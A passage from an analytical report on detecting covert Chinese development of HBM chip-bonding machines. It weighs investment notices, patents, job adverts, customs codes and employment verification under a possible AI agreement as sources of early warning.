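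| June 2026 | AMEC | Guotou Jixin buys 800 million yuan of shares in a 1.5 billion sale | AMEC |
| July 2026 | Piotech | 4.6 billion yuan share sale, completed | Piotech |
| 14 October 2026 | iSABers | 250 million yuan from 18 investors, including up to 35 million from AMEC | iSABers |
| 15 October 2026 | Nuohe Jianwei, a hybrid-bonder startup | Naura pays about 405 million yuan for the whole firm | A Beijing fund for chip equipment |

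The last column matters because not every investment pays for toolmaking. When Piotech bought into Xinfeng Precision and Naura bought Nuohe Jianwei, the cash went to the sellers. The deals may still speed up toolmaking by giving a small firm engineers and customers, but they don't belong in a total for "bonder funding".

Piotech (拓荆科技) proposed a share sale of 4.6 billion yuan in *关于本次募集资金投向属于科技创新领域的说明* (2025), which allots 2 billion to a research centre, 1.5 billion to a manufacturing base and 1.1 billion to working capital. TrendForce's *Multi-Billion Boost Powers China's 2025 Chip Equipment Drive* (2025) described the money as mainly for the manufacturing base, but the filing allots more to the research centre. Piotech mainly makes deposition machines, so most of the money may have nothing to do with bonding.

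AMEC's share sale is weak evidence that finance ministry money indirectly supported iSABers' bonders. AMEC invested in iSABers in March, a Big Fund III sub-fund bought AMEC shares in June, and AMEC invested in iSABers again in October. But AMEC raised the June money as part of an acquisition, and its October contribution to iSABers was at most 35 million yuan, which it could easily have found elsewhere. The state's stake in AMEC probably shows little more than influence over an investor in bonders.

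iSABers sells thermocompression and hybrid bonders, along with machines that bond at room temperature in a very high vacuum. It also bonds wafers for customers as a service, including for tiny mechanical sensors. The October round became public because AMEC's chairman sits on its board, which made AMEC's small contribution a related-party transaction. From that one notice an outsider can work out the value of the whole firm. AMEC was to pay 35 million yuan for 0.5%, which implies about 7 billion, nearly three times the price that investors had put on Jianke a year earlier. Enthusiasm for bonding had clearly grown, though an AI investment boom could explain that without any change in the machines.

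*设备龙头北方华创4.05亿收购诺合键维，先进封装布局提速* (张, 2026) reports that Nuohe Jianwei started in April 2025 with 350 million yuan of capital. The firm lost 29.9 million that year and 9.4 million in the first half of 2026, leaving net assets of 311 million at the end of June. It had therefore used up about 39 million yuan, less than $6 million. In that time it had built a machine that Naura credited with nanometre-level alignment and repeat orders. Naura has a reason to praise a firm it is buying, and the startup may have inherited earlier work. Even so, developing a hybrid bonder can evidently cost too little to stand out in a state budget.

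### Orders, research and customers

Besides notices of deals, listed toolmakers publish annual and half-year reports, and a firm that wants to list publishes a prospectus. The prospectus gives the most detail, including several years of accounts and a section on customers and suppliers, but it appears only once, often when the firm already has a product to sell. After that, annual reports show revenue, research spending and stocks of unfinished machines. A jump in prepaid orders would be a better sign of approaching capacity than any announcement about technology, because customers rarely pay deposits for machines they do not intend to use.

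SBT Ultrasonic, a Shanghai-listed maker of ultrasonic equipment, shows the uses and limits of such disclosure. Its chairman, Zhou Hongjian, took part in a joint investor briefing with six other companies on 6 May 2026. Xinhua's *Tackling Technologies, Researching New Products, Expanding Markets* reports that SBT spent 160 million yuan on research in 2025, up 26% from the year before and equal to 20.67% of its revenue. That implies revenue of about 774 million yuan. Zhou said the company's acoustic microscopes, which detect gaps inside bonded chips, had won orders from "leading domestic memory customers", and that its ultrasonic thermocompression bonders had "also secured orders".

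Zhou linked memory customers only to SBT's microscopes, so the statement is not evidence that a Chinese memory maker ordered its thermocompression bonders. The bonder orders were reported without a customer, number or value, and could have come from a firm that packages simple sensors. The research figure is also hard to use, because SBT sells equipment for making batteries and other products too and gave no separate amount for bonders. An ultrasonic bonder adds vibration to heat and pressure, and a chipmaker might well be unable to use one for HBM.

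Other firms are equally vague about their buyers. Piotech referred to customers by type of chip, and Naura wrote that Nuohe Jianwei was testing machines with "top clients". This vagueness has ordinary reasons, since chipmakers do not want rivals to know which tools they use, and a customer under American sanctions may not want attention. Chinese securities rules also let companies withhold commercial and state secrets, so a firm supplying a hidden packaging plant could probably leave it out of its reports legally.

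A company's shareholders are sometimes a clue to customers it hasn't named. Hua Hong's venture fund bought 0.85% of Jianke, too small a stake to give it any control. Chipmakers often invest in suppliers whose machines they are trying or hope to try, so Hua Hong is a plausible customer for Jianke, though the fund may simply want a return. If a memory maker bought a stake in a bonding firm, that would deserve a closer look for the same reason.

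Companies' claims about progress deserve more suspicion than their accounts, because auditors check the accounts. Piotech wrote in its September 2025 share sale filing that its bonding and measuring equipment had achieved volume production in advanced memory and image sensors. Jianke's revenue had been close to zero in the first half of that year, but its audited revenue for the following months might have tested the claim. Naura said that Nuohe Jianwei's machine had received repeat orders but was still in trials, and that talks about further orders were under way. A customer can order a second test machine without being ready to use either in production. Naura also reported bulk orders for its own hybrid bonder in its half-year results. Like other firms' reported deliveries, these orders would need confirmation from customers.

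### How much warning the money gives

Public records of deals are excellent evidence for finding companies to watch. Jianke, iSABers and Nuohe Jianwei all appeared in them within about a year, along with their owners and product types. Someone who had never heard of these companies could have drawn up a decent list of Chinese hybrid-bonder makers from a few dozen pages of notices. A monitor can then look for the listed companies' patents, adverts and imports.

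The toolmakers' fundraising is weaker evidence of a state program to escape foreign suppliers. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, attributes it to AI investment, growing memory production and the replacement of imports. The first two would exist without export controls. Yicai Global cites a forecast by the research firm Yole Group that annual sales of hybrid-bonding equipment will grow by more than 21% a year to $397 million in 2030, which is enough to interest private investors.

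Governments elsewhere also fund toolmakers. Lace, a Norwegian startup developing a new kind of lithography, raised $40 million in early 2026, partly from a Norwegian state investment company and a Spanish public technology fund. Norway is not suspected of planning to make chips in secret. If investments like this are common in countries with no program, their likelihood ratio will be modest, even when the investor is a government body.

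Some of the money will also achieve nothing. In July 2022 Chinese anti-corruption investigators announced a case against Ding Wenwu, then the head of the Big Fund. Honest spending can be wasteful as well. Naura already had a hybrid bonder, which it said had passed a customer's tests, when it bought Nuohe Jianwei. China had paid for two competing designs, and one may now disappear. The capital a firm raises is therefore, at best, a very loose upper limit on what it can build.

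The amounts are also small by the standards of chip policy. Jianke's new cash, the two iSABers rounds and Nuohe Jianwei's starting capital come to about 1.9 billion yuan, of which Big Fund III supplied less than a quarter. The total equals about 0.5% of the fund's capital. Monitors would learn almost nothing about bonders from a large increase in a state's chip budget, and a government could hide a bonder program in the budget of a university or an arms company. Finding no such funding in another country's records would therefore be weak evidence that no program existed.

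Funding can lead or lag the equipment by years. The founding of Nuohe Jianwei in April 2025 would have been an early sign to anyone who noticed it and guessed the firm's purpose, but most people first heard of the firm 18 months later, when Naura announced the purchase. Big Fund III took its stake in Jianke after the first shipments but before the expansion that the money was meant to fund, which covered research, production capacity and running costs. The September 2025 notice may therefore have been an early sign that China would build many hybrid bonders, though it came too late to give warning that China could build them at all.

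### What foreigners can no longer look up

In 2023 Chinese authorities restricted or cut off overseas access to databases of company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and official statistics, according to the Wall Street Journal's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box*. Company registrations are the most useful of these for tracing investments, and procurement documents could have shown public institutes buying parts or machines.

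The best-documented case of restricted access to company data is Wind, a Shanghai financial data provider. Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reported that overseas users could no longer see companies' shareholding structures and ultimate controllers. Even some Hong Kong branches of Chinese state-owned financial firms lost access, according to ThePrint, and a Wind salesperson there blamed the law on moving data across borders. More than ten overseas Wind customers told Bloomberg (2023) that they could still use the rest of the service. Bloomberg also reported that Tianyancha and Qichacha had already been closed to users outside mainland China for some time.

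The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) found that scholars continued their research, with more effort, after losing access to theses, conference papers and yearbooks in CNKI, the main Chinese academic database. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) describes data brokers supplying what foreigners could no longer get directly, but also a crackdown on foreign due-diligence firms and a broader anti-espionage law. An analyst in China who collects company records for a foreign monitor may now be at personal risk.

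The government later relaxed some of the limits. Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that Qichacha had become the first business database to pass a data-export security review and would launch a platform for overseas users. The regulator still decides what such a platform may show.

The Big Fund is still visible despite the limits. Reuters took the fund's shareholder list from Tianyancha in 2024, a year after the cut-off, and Chinese newspapers were still publishing registry changes in October 2026. Exchange notices remain on open websites. But foreign monitors can no longer search freely to list every company in which Guotou Jixin holds a stake, or to trace the owners of an obscure parts supplier through four layers of holding companies. Newspapers do that work for investments that might affect a share price. They have little reason to do it for an unlisted workshop owned by a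 defence institute, where a state would be more likely to put a program it wanted to hide.

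## Patents and job adverts

An unlisted workshop can stay out of the financial press, but it still has to hire engineers, who may want patents on what they design. Patents give far more technical detail than company notices, but they are usually published a year and a half after filing. Job adverts appear without that delay but give very little detail.

### How long a patent stays out of sight

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, in return for a public description of it. China's Patent Law requires the description to be clear enough for a technician in the field to carry out the invention (2008 text, available online from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). The patent office publishes an application within 18 months of filing, or sooner if the applicant asks.

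South Korea has a similar delay between filing and publication. Samsung and the bonder maker Hanwha Semitech filed their first joint patent application there on 22 January 2024, and it became public on 29 July 2025, according to Patentrip's *Samsung, Hanwha Semitek Team Up on First-Ever SMT Patent Filings* (2025). It concerned machines that mount components on circuit boards, which are much less demanding than HBM bonders. Still, a joint filing shows that a chipmaker and a toolmaker are developing something together, even though they might not announce it. A joint filing by a Chinese memory maker and a bonder firm would therefore be valuable evidence, even 18 months late.

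China also has a faster route, the utility model, which protects the shape or structure of a product for ten years instead of the usual twenty. The patent office grants and announces a utility model after a preliminary check, without the full examination an invention patent needs, so the design often becomes public within a year. Processes do not qualify, so a toolmaker could register the heated head of a bonder this way, but a memory maker could not register a bonding recipe. The equipment patents that monitors most want to see can therefore become public sooner. In the earlier 48-month example, a utility model published eight months after filing would give 28 months of lead time instead of 18. Applicants may file for both rights on the same day, so a later invention patent may cover a part the monitor has already counted.

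The delay can be much longer when a startup recruits from an established toolmaker. Under rules in force since January 2024, translated in China IP Law Update's *Translation of China's Amended Implementing Regulations of the Patent Law*, an invention that engineers make within a year of leaving a job still belongs to the old employer if it relates to their old duties. The startup therefore has a reason to wait a year before filing, so its first application might not be published until 30 months after the hiring. The hybrid-bonder startup Nuohe Jianwei began in April 2025. Even an invention patent application filed on its first day could have stayed unpublished until October 2026, when Naura announced that it was buying the firm.

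### Patents that nobody outside can read

A 2004 regulation, also hosted by WIPO, sets separate rules for defence patents. Applications go to a special office by hand or confidential post. The public gazette later lists only the filing date, grant date and patent number. The claims and abstract go into an internal bulletin that is a state secret. Inventions that the state classes as top secret cannot get a defence patent.

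Staff from the defence office also look through ordinary applications and, with the civilian office's consent, can move one into the secret system. So an engineer at a private toolmaker might file in the usual way and never see the application published. The 2024 rules extend secrecy to inventions that touch on national security or other "significant" interests outside defence. These could plausibly include a bonder for civilian AI chips.

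A monitor could count secret patents from the gazette but could not tell whether any of them concerned bonders. Defense Mirror's *China Offers 4038 Military Patents for Civilian Use* (2018) reports that the military's patent office declassified more than 4,000 of these patents at once in April 2018.

Foreign patent databases have a related gap. Before applying for a foreign patent on an invention made in China, an applicant must ask the Chinese patent office for a secrecy review, which can take up to six months. The Chinese inventions in American or European records are therefore mostly those that officials could have held back but did not.

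### Who holds the bonding patents

Knowmade, a French patent consultancy, has published the most detailed count of hybrid-bonding patents, *Hybrid Bonding Patent Landscape Analysis* (Baron, 2024). Baron searched a patent database and selected the relevant results by hand. The study covers more than 5,800 patents and applications published worldwide up to January 2024. These belong to more than 1,600 families, each protecting a single invention in one or more countries, so the number of documents is about 3.6 times the number of inventions.

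Baron sorts the inventions by whether they claim a bonded chip, a bonding process, or equipment. Only equipment claims are close evidence of toolmaking. A process patent might cover how to clean a wafer with plasma or how long to heat it afterwards, while an equipment patent might cover the stage that moves the wafer or the cameras that line up the dies.

Memory makers hold many patents on chip designs and manufacturing processes. From 2017 to January 2024, the Chinese flash-memory maker YMTC published 119 hybrid-bonding patents, against 83 for Samsung by the end of 2023 and 11 for SK Hynix, according to Knowmade's *YMTC’s Hybrid Bonding Patents* (2025). YMTC's patents mostly describe new memory designs, and its process patents cover such things as graphene barriers that stop copper from spreading and methods for cutting bonded wafers. A chipmaker could own all of these and still buy every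 bonder abroad, so YMTC's higher count doesn't show that China leads in bonding machines.

The patents are evidently good, since Samsung was reportedly preparing to license some of them for its own flash memory. A rival's willingness to pay is better evidence of quality than the number of patents. A few of the patents are close to toolmaking. One YMTC invention uses laser measurements to adjust the position of wafers during bonding, a task the bonding machine performs. A customer with that knowledge could greatly help a domestic toolmaker.

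Equipment and materials suppliers came late to hybrid bonding, after 2020 according to Knowmade's *Advanced semiconductor packaging* (2024), which gives Applied Materials of the United States and Resonac of Japan as examples. The report discusses three Chinese newcomers, the memory maker CXMT and the packaging firms SJSemi and TongFu, but not Piotech Jianke, which was by then four years old. This may be partly because patents are published with a delay, so a search that ends in January 2024 will miss most invention patents filed after about July 2022. Knowmade concludes that Chinese firms can get around American restrictions through advanced packaging. Its evidence supports this for packaging methods, but hardly at all for packaging equipment.

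The same article shows that patents can reveal an unfamiliar toolmaker. Fozhixin Microelectronics, a Chinese equipment supplier, was one of the most active newcomers in fan-out packaging, which spreads a chip's connections over a larger area.

The Korea Institute of Intellectual Property Promotion instead looked at patents registered in the United States that scored well on a Korean grading system, according to TrendForce's *South Korea's HBM Lead Reportedly Under Strain* (2025). TSMC came first, ahead of Samsung, Micron and IBM, and the institute also noted YMTC's rise. Grading removes many worthless patents. But Knowmade found that YMTC had filed most of its process patents only in China, so a search of American registrations would miss them, along with the patents of any toolmaker that sells only to Chinese customers. TSMC's portfolio includes bonding equipment as well as processes, but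 TSMC is a chipmaker, so an equipment patent does not prove that its owner sells machines.

There seems to be no public count of Chinese patents on thermocompression bonders, the machines that matter most for HBM today. Knowmade defines hybrid bonding as joining without solder, which excludes these machines. The public mostly sees litigation, such as the dispute between Hanmi and Hanwha Semitech. That dispute was still going on when SK Hynix ordered seven bonders from ASMPT, a rival of both companies, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). A similar suit against a Chinese firm would suggest that a competitor took the firm's machine seriously.

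A monitor could fill in the missing count of equipment patents fairly cheaply. For hybrid bonding, Knowmade sells a spreadsheet for 4,990 euros that marks which of the 1,600 patent families concern equipment. For thermocompression bonding, the monitor would have to start with patents from known toolmakers and check the claims for parts that only a machine has.

### Why the count is a poor measure

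Utility models are the fastest patent sign of a new machine, but also the one most likely to be worthless. Chinese patent numbers are inflated, and *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents* describes a mass of low-quality patents, most of them utility models. Local governments long subsidized patents, which gave firms a reason to file whether or not they meant to build anything. In January 2024, officials began to reject utility models that obviously lacked inventiveness, yet they still granted about 1.46 million in 2025.

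Even good patents can be cheap. In 2015 a Canadian-owned company paid about 30 million euros for about 7,000 patents and applications that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. That is roughly 4,300 euros each. CXMT later licensed many of them. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that CXMT did not make an annual profit until 2025.

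A state that wants to hide its program can choose not to file patents. It gives up the right to sue imitators, but that matters little if the machines never leave a guarded building. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of hidden programs leave a visible equipment patent, and that 5% of states without a program have one too. A monitor who starts at a 10% probability of a hidden program and finds no patent should lower the estimate only to about 8.6%. Any plausible rates would give a similarly small change. Equipment patents are a sign of commercial toolmaking, and monitors should not expect them to reveal much about other programs.

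### When a known team stops filing

A halt in publishing has occasionally been a very good sign of a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. The inference worked because many leading scientists had stopped at the same time, in a field where they had been racing to publish.

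A bonder team that stops filing patent applications might have moved to secret work. It might also have finished its design and started production, which would matter just as much to a monitor. But the project may have failed, or the chief engineer may have left. After a takeover, new applications may carry the parent company's name. Some firms think secrecy protects a design better than a patent. China also restricted foreign access to patent databases in 2023, so the monitor's own data could be incomplete.

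National policy can also change patent counts for every company. SLW's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* reports that fall in invention patent grants and suggests it was perhaps partly because subsidies ended. China IP Law Update's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026) reports a fall of only about 7% for the whole year. CNIPA, the Chinese patent office, granted 1.045 million invention patents in 2024, so grants in the second half of 2025 must have risen by about 18% from a year earlier. A drop of a quarter in one toolmaker's grants in the first half of 2025 would therefore have reflected a national swing that soon reversed.

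Utility model grants fell by 27% in 2025, so a team that used to get four a year should have expected about 2.9. If grants arrive independently of each other, such a team has a 5% chance of getting none in a year, and a monitor who watches 100 of these teams would see about five get none by chance. The real number would be higher because firms tend to file in batches. For a team that used to get 20 a year, a year with none would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

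A halt in patent filings also takes a long time to notice. If a team stops filing invention patents in January, its earlier applications can keep appearing until the middle of the following year, and the monitor then has to wait longer to be sure the gap is real.

The inventors' names, which Chinese patent applications must list, are often more useful than the number of applications a company files. If engineers from a team that has stopped filing appear on another firm's patents, they have probably changed jobs. The case for secret work is much stronger if several of them disappear from patents, papers and conference programmes at about the same time.

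### Following the engineers

Employees' careers can reveal expertise that patents do not contain. Wang and colleagues trace CXMT's rise partly through the people it hired. Karl-Heinz Kuesters had spent 24 years at Siemens, Infineon and Qimonda, where he ran early development of the type of memory cell that CXMT uses. He could tell its engineers which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to get a laboratory cell into volume production. Another executive, Ping Er-xuan, had worked at Micron, SanDisk and Applied Materials. CXMT also recruited heavily in South Korea and Taiwan, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it.

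This is a persuasive account of how CXMT learned to make memory, but it covers only one successful company and was written ten years after that company started. Wang and colleagues give no error rate and do not compare CXMT with firms that hired equally well and failed. One such firm was the Wuhan chipmaker HSMC, which hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as its chief executive in 2019 and collapsed without going into production. To an outsider at the time, the two companies' recruitment would have looked much the same.

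To follow a program while it is under way, analysts can combine three types of record. Professional profiles show where people worked before, though people write them for employers and update them irregularly. Affiliations on academic papers link university groups to companies and defence institutes. Job adverts show which skills a firm currently lacks, but they may disappear once the firm fills the post, so analysts have to collect them continuously.

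Most of the posts in a bonder project exist throughout precision engineering. The table gives a rough guide.

| Post advertised | What it suggests | Who else might advertise it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermocompression or hybrid bonding process engineer, at a machine maker | A bonder project | Few machine makers, but many chipmakers and packaging plants |
| Bond-head designer | A bonder project | Makers of bonders for simpler chips |
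| Die-to-wafer alignment engineer | Work on a hybrid bonder | Makers of measuring and inspection tools |
| Field-service engineer for bonders, near a memory factory | Machines already at a customer's site | Local offices of foreign bonder makers |
| Motion-control, machine-vision or precision-stage engineer | Very little | Makers of lithography tools, laser cutters, robots and medical scanners |
| Mechanical designer, embedded-software engineer or buyer | Nothing | Almost any machinery firm |

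A search for 键合, the Chinese word for bonding, also finds wire bonding, a much older way of connecting chips with fine metal wires. Searching for 混合键合 (hybrid bonding) or 热压键合 (thermocompression bonding) is safer but will miss a cautious employer who asks only for "semiconductor equipment experience". A group of related job adverts is better evidence than any single job title, particularly if a firm with no history in chip tools advertises for a bond-head designer, an alignment specialist and a thermal engineer within a few months.

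The mix of jobs a firm advertises can also indicate its progress. A firm needs designers first, then process engineers to get the prototype working, and eventually service engineers to look after machines at customers' factories. The location of service jobs can help identify the customer. CXMT's main site is in Hefei, and Wang and colleagues describe two packaging and testing firms next to it, one of which gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. If a toolmaker advertised for bonder technicians there, few firms could be the customer.

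Job adverts are poor evidence of a project's size. An advert may cover ten posts or repeat an earlier advert for the same post. Some firms keep vacancies online to look as if they are growing. A state can also staff a project without advertising, by transferring people from its institutes or approaching them privately, and may have them work under false names.

Nobody seems to have published error rates for finding bonder projects this way. One test would be whether the method flags firms already known from investment records, such as Jianke and iSABers, but not some ordinary makers of precision machines. Having few known firms would limit this test. If there were ten and the method found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The test would also cover only firms that made little effort to hide.

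### Monitoring employment under an agreement

An AI agreement could give monitors much better information about who works on what. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think interviews and whistleblower programs are likely to work for verifying many kinds of claims, including claims about AI chip production.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI research. Several concern employment. Governments could use financial intelligence to detect hiring, interview researchers, test them with polygraphs, or require monitoring software on their work devices. Scher informally ranks the methods by weighing their effectiveness against their drawbacks, including loss of privacy. Of the eight methods for finding covert projects, whistleblowers rank first,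 interviews fourth and polygraphs seventh. Monitoring software ranks third of the twelve methods for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors.

Scher's proposals don't cover bonder engineers, but the methods would apply to them too. Interviews would probably be the most useful, because an engineer who had spent three years on a bond head would struggle to give a convincing false account of that time. Monitoring software would be less useful because it covers declared workplaces, which would not include a secret toolmaker.

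The loss of privacy depends mainly on how many people the monitors watch. Scher puts the number of relevant AI researchers at perhaps tens of thousands, but estimates range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who counts as relevant. The number of relevant toolmakers also depends on the definition. Few people have designed a bonder, but a great many could work on one, as the last two rows of the table suggest.

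Suppose monitors screen 100,000 precision engineers, 200 of whom work on a secret bonder, with a method that flags 80% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. They would flag 160 people from the project and 4,990 others, so about 97% of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. Polygraphs may well do worse, since, as Scher notes, scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

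To protect researchers, Scher suggests that software could analyse the data from their work devices, so that inspectors see less of it, and that a researcher's own government could oversee the interviews. Government oversight would protect an engineer from foreign inspectors, but if that government runs the secret program, its official would be in the room while the engineer decides what to say. A confidential channel for whistleblowers avoids this problem and requires no surveillance of anyone who does not come forward. Scher proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of penalties.

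## Imports of machine parts

A toolmaker that files no patents and advertises no jobs still needs parts, and some of the best come from abroad. Customs officers record every legal shipment under a numbered code, and governments publish the totals each month. The totals come out quickly and are mostly free, but they are far too coarse to reveal a program to build bonders. Sellers and licensing officials have better records, which name the buyer, but rarely publish them.

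### What a bonder maker buys

Nobody seems to have published a list of the imported parts in a Chinese bonder, so the table lists the parts a bonder would need to do its job and the countries where well-known makers of each part are based.

| Part | Job in the bonder | Some countries that sell it | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision stage | Moves the die or wafer into place | Germany, United States, Japan | Makers of microscopes and laser cutters |
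| Linear motor | Drives the stage without gears | Switzerland, Netherlands, Japan | Machine-tool builders |
| Position encoder | Measures where the stage is | Germany, United Kingdom, Japan | Machine-tool and robot builders |
| Pulse heater | Heats the bond head and lets it cool within seconds | Japan, United States | Makers of displays and simpler bonders |
| Camera and lens | Finds the alignment marks | Germany, Japan, United States | Almost any automated factory |
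| Control electronics | Coordinate motion, force and heat | Israel, Germany, Japan | Makers of robots and medical scanners |

Pulse heaters and the finest encoders look like the best parts to watch. Few other machines need such a heater, and only a handful of firms, such as Heidenhain in Germany and Renishaw in the United Kingdom, are known for very fine encoders. Camera orders are almost no evidence of a program to build packaging equipment.

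Toolmakers can often switch suppliers. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, names Japan and the United States as the largest suppliers of subcomponents for chipmaking tools in general. McGuire adds that toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing vendors, so a monitor watching one encoder maker may see its sales to China stop while the toolmaker switches to another brand. Domestic parts are also an option. In Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift*, a Taiwanese toolmaking executive says that Chinese versions exist of every foreign chipmaking component, though they may be less durable and precise.

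### Where the customs codes put them

Most countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, whose first six digits mean the same thing in every country that uses it. Heading 8486 covers chip machinery, and bonders that join dies belong in subheading 8486.40. The UN Statistics Division's *HS, 2017* defines this subheading as machines for making or repairing the masks that carry circuit patterns, for assembling chips, or for lifting or loading the other goods in the heading. A thermocompression bonder therefore shares a code with a robot that carries wafers around a factory.

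Countries can add their own digits to the shared tariff code. China has a line for "other" equipment for assembling and packaging chips, which customs counts in both units and kilograms, according to the tariff database Treayo. A thermocompression bonder would probably fall there. A monitor can divide the import value by the number of units to see whether the average machine is getting more expensive. The Southeast Asian line, which the Myanmar Trade Portal reproduces, is less helpful because it groups die-attach machines with wire bonders, encapsulation equipment and wafer transport.

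Even the boundary between six-digit codes can be unclear. An American customs ruling, *The tariff classification of an automatic dicing saw from Japan*, put the saw under 8486.20, the code for machines that make chips, because cutting wafers into dies comes before assembly steps such as die bonding. By the same reasoning, an importer could argue that a hybrid bonder for whole wafers belongs in 8486.20 too. The two main kinds of hybrid bonder might then appear in different import totals.

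Parts are harder to find in trade data than machines. Parts of chip machinery have a code, 8486.90, but under the classification rules a part with its own heading usually goes under that heading instead. The machined body of a bond head might count as a chip-machinery part, but the motor would be classified with motors and the encoder with measuring instruments, alongside those bound for lathes, display factories and hospitals. Cameras also have their own heading, which Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, groups with video equipment.

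### Checking China's figures for 2025

Chinese customs data come out quickly. A broker's note, *China Semicap Imports Tracker* (2025), analysed the September figures by 27 October. Revisions take longer. Japan's finance ministry published its revised totals for 2025, *令和7年分（確々報）* (2026), on 12 March 2026.

Analysts usually check a country's trade figures against those of its partners, known as mirror statistics. China's recorded imports from Japan, for example, should roughly equal Japan's recorded exports to China. The two never match exactly, because import values normally include freight and insurance, goods can leave in one year and arrive in the next, and the two customs services may disagree about a product's code or the origin of a shipment that passed through Hong Kong.

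An unexplained gap between China's recorded imports and toolmakers' reported sales could point to hidden trade, so the usual size of that gap matters. China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, up 4% on 2024, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). SEAJ's *2025年の世界半導体製造装置販売額は前年比15％増の1,351億ドル* (2026), which compiles monthly data from more than 95 toolmakers, puts their 2025 sales to China at a similar $49.3 billion, almost unchanged from 2024.

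The gap is $1.8 billion, or 3.5%, which would pay for about 900 of the latest thermocompression bonders from South Korea's Hanmi. Hanmi sells each one for about 3 billion won, or roughly $2 million, according to Hong (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*.

The two totals also measure different things. An earlier Silverado study, *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, added up six codes, which cover:

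- machines for making silicon crystals and wafers (8486.10)
- machines for making chips (8486.20)
- the mixture of mask-making, assembly and handling machines (8486.40)
- parts (8486.90)
- electrical testers for wafers and chips (9030.82)
- optical inspection instruments (9031.41)

These codes also cover machines for making solar panels and parts of machines for making displays, but they leave out some chip equipment. The 2023 total included $244 million of Chinese goods that had come back to China. The toolmakers' figure may include Chinese firms' sales inside China, which import data don't count. Given these differences, the two figures probably agree partly by chance.

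Analysts who use the same customs data can reach very different totals. Silverado attributes 9% of China's 2025 equipment imports, about $4.6 billion, to the United States, while Nikkei Asia puts direct imports from the United States at about $2 billion. The most likely explanation is that Nikkei counted fewer customs codes, perhaps leaving out parts or inspection instruments. A monitor who switched from one series to the other without noticing would mistake the $2.6 billion difference for a change in trade.

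A comparison with Japan can mislead in a different way. China Economic Review's *Japan’s chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics* cites the Japanese chamber of commerce in China, which reported that Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell 2.3% to $14 billion in 2025. That implies $14.3 billion in 2024, the same amount that Chinese customs recorded as imports from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025).

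The chamber almost certainly used China's import records to measure Japan's exports to China. Its $14 billion was 8.5% of those exports, which implies a total of about $165 billion. Chinese customs recorded imports from Japan of $164.8 billion, according to a Beijing university's trade monitor, *中日货物贸易月度监测报告* (2026). Comparing the two totals is therefore not an independent check on either.

The chamber put total trade in both directions at $343.3 billion. Subtracting the $164.8 billion that went from Japan to China leaves $178.5 billion, which should be Japan's own record of its imports from China. China recorded only $157.4 billion in exports to Japan, a gap of 13% in ordinary trade between two countries with good customs services. A similar gap in the $14 billion of chip equipment would be about $1.9 billion.

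### How small a program would look

If a state built 36 bonders in a year, each worth $2 million, and imported parts made up a third of their value, the parts would cost $24 million, or $2 million a month. That is about 0.05% of China's equipment imports, and most of the parts would not be recorded under chip-machinery codes. In September 2025, China's equipment imports came to $7.1 billion, 68% more than in August. That increase was more than 1,400 times the program's monthly spending on parts.

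Chinese customs also break imports down by province, which helps somewhat. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) uses regional data to show equipment imports concentrating in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) estimates CXMT's exports from shipments out of the places where the company has factories. The same method could work for a toolmaker in a province that imports little. Anhui, CXMT's home, imported $3.8 billion of goods of all kinds from Japan in 2025, against $41.5 billion for Guangdong, so an unusual purchase of encoders would be easier to see there. But customs normally assign goods to the province where the importing company is registered, so encoders ordered by a trading firm in Shanghai would count as Shanghai's imports.

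A narrow code can also mislead. China's imports of wire bonders rose 93% in units in the first four months of 2026, while its total equipment imports fell 13% in value. SemiAnalysis interprets the rise as a build-up of mainstream assembly capacity. Wire bonders cannot build HBM, so a monitor who used "bonder imports" to measure AI packaging would have been badly wrong.

The only real advantage of parts data is timing. SemiAnalysis estimates that chipmaking tools arrive 6 to 18 months before the production they are for. Parts for a domestic tool should arrive earlier still, because the toolmaker has to build and qualify the machine. In the imaginary 48-month program, parts for the first prototype might arrive in month 26 and enter the published data in month 27, which gives 21 months of lead time, three more than the patent. But that shipment would be too small for anyone to notice. The larger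 order for a production run would still be tiny, and it might enter the data in month 39, leaving only nine months of lead time.

### Records that name the buyer

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to searching for hidden data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. The supply chain for motors and cameras is wider, so monitors need records of who bought each part, which customs totals don't include.

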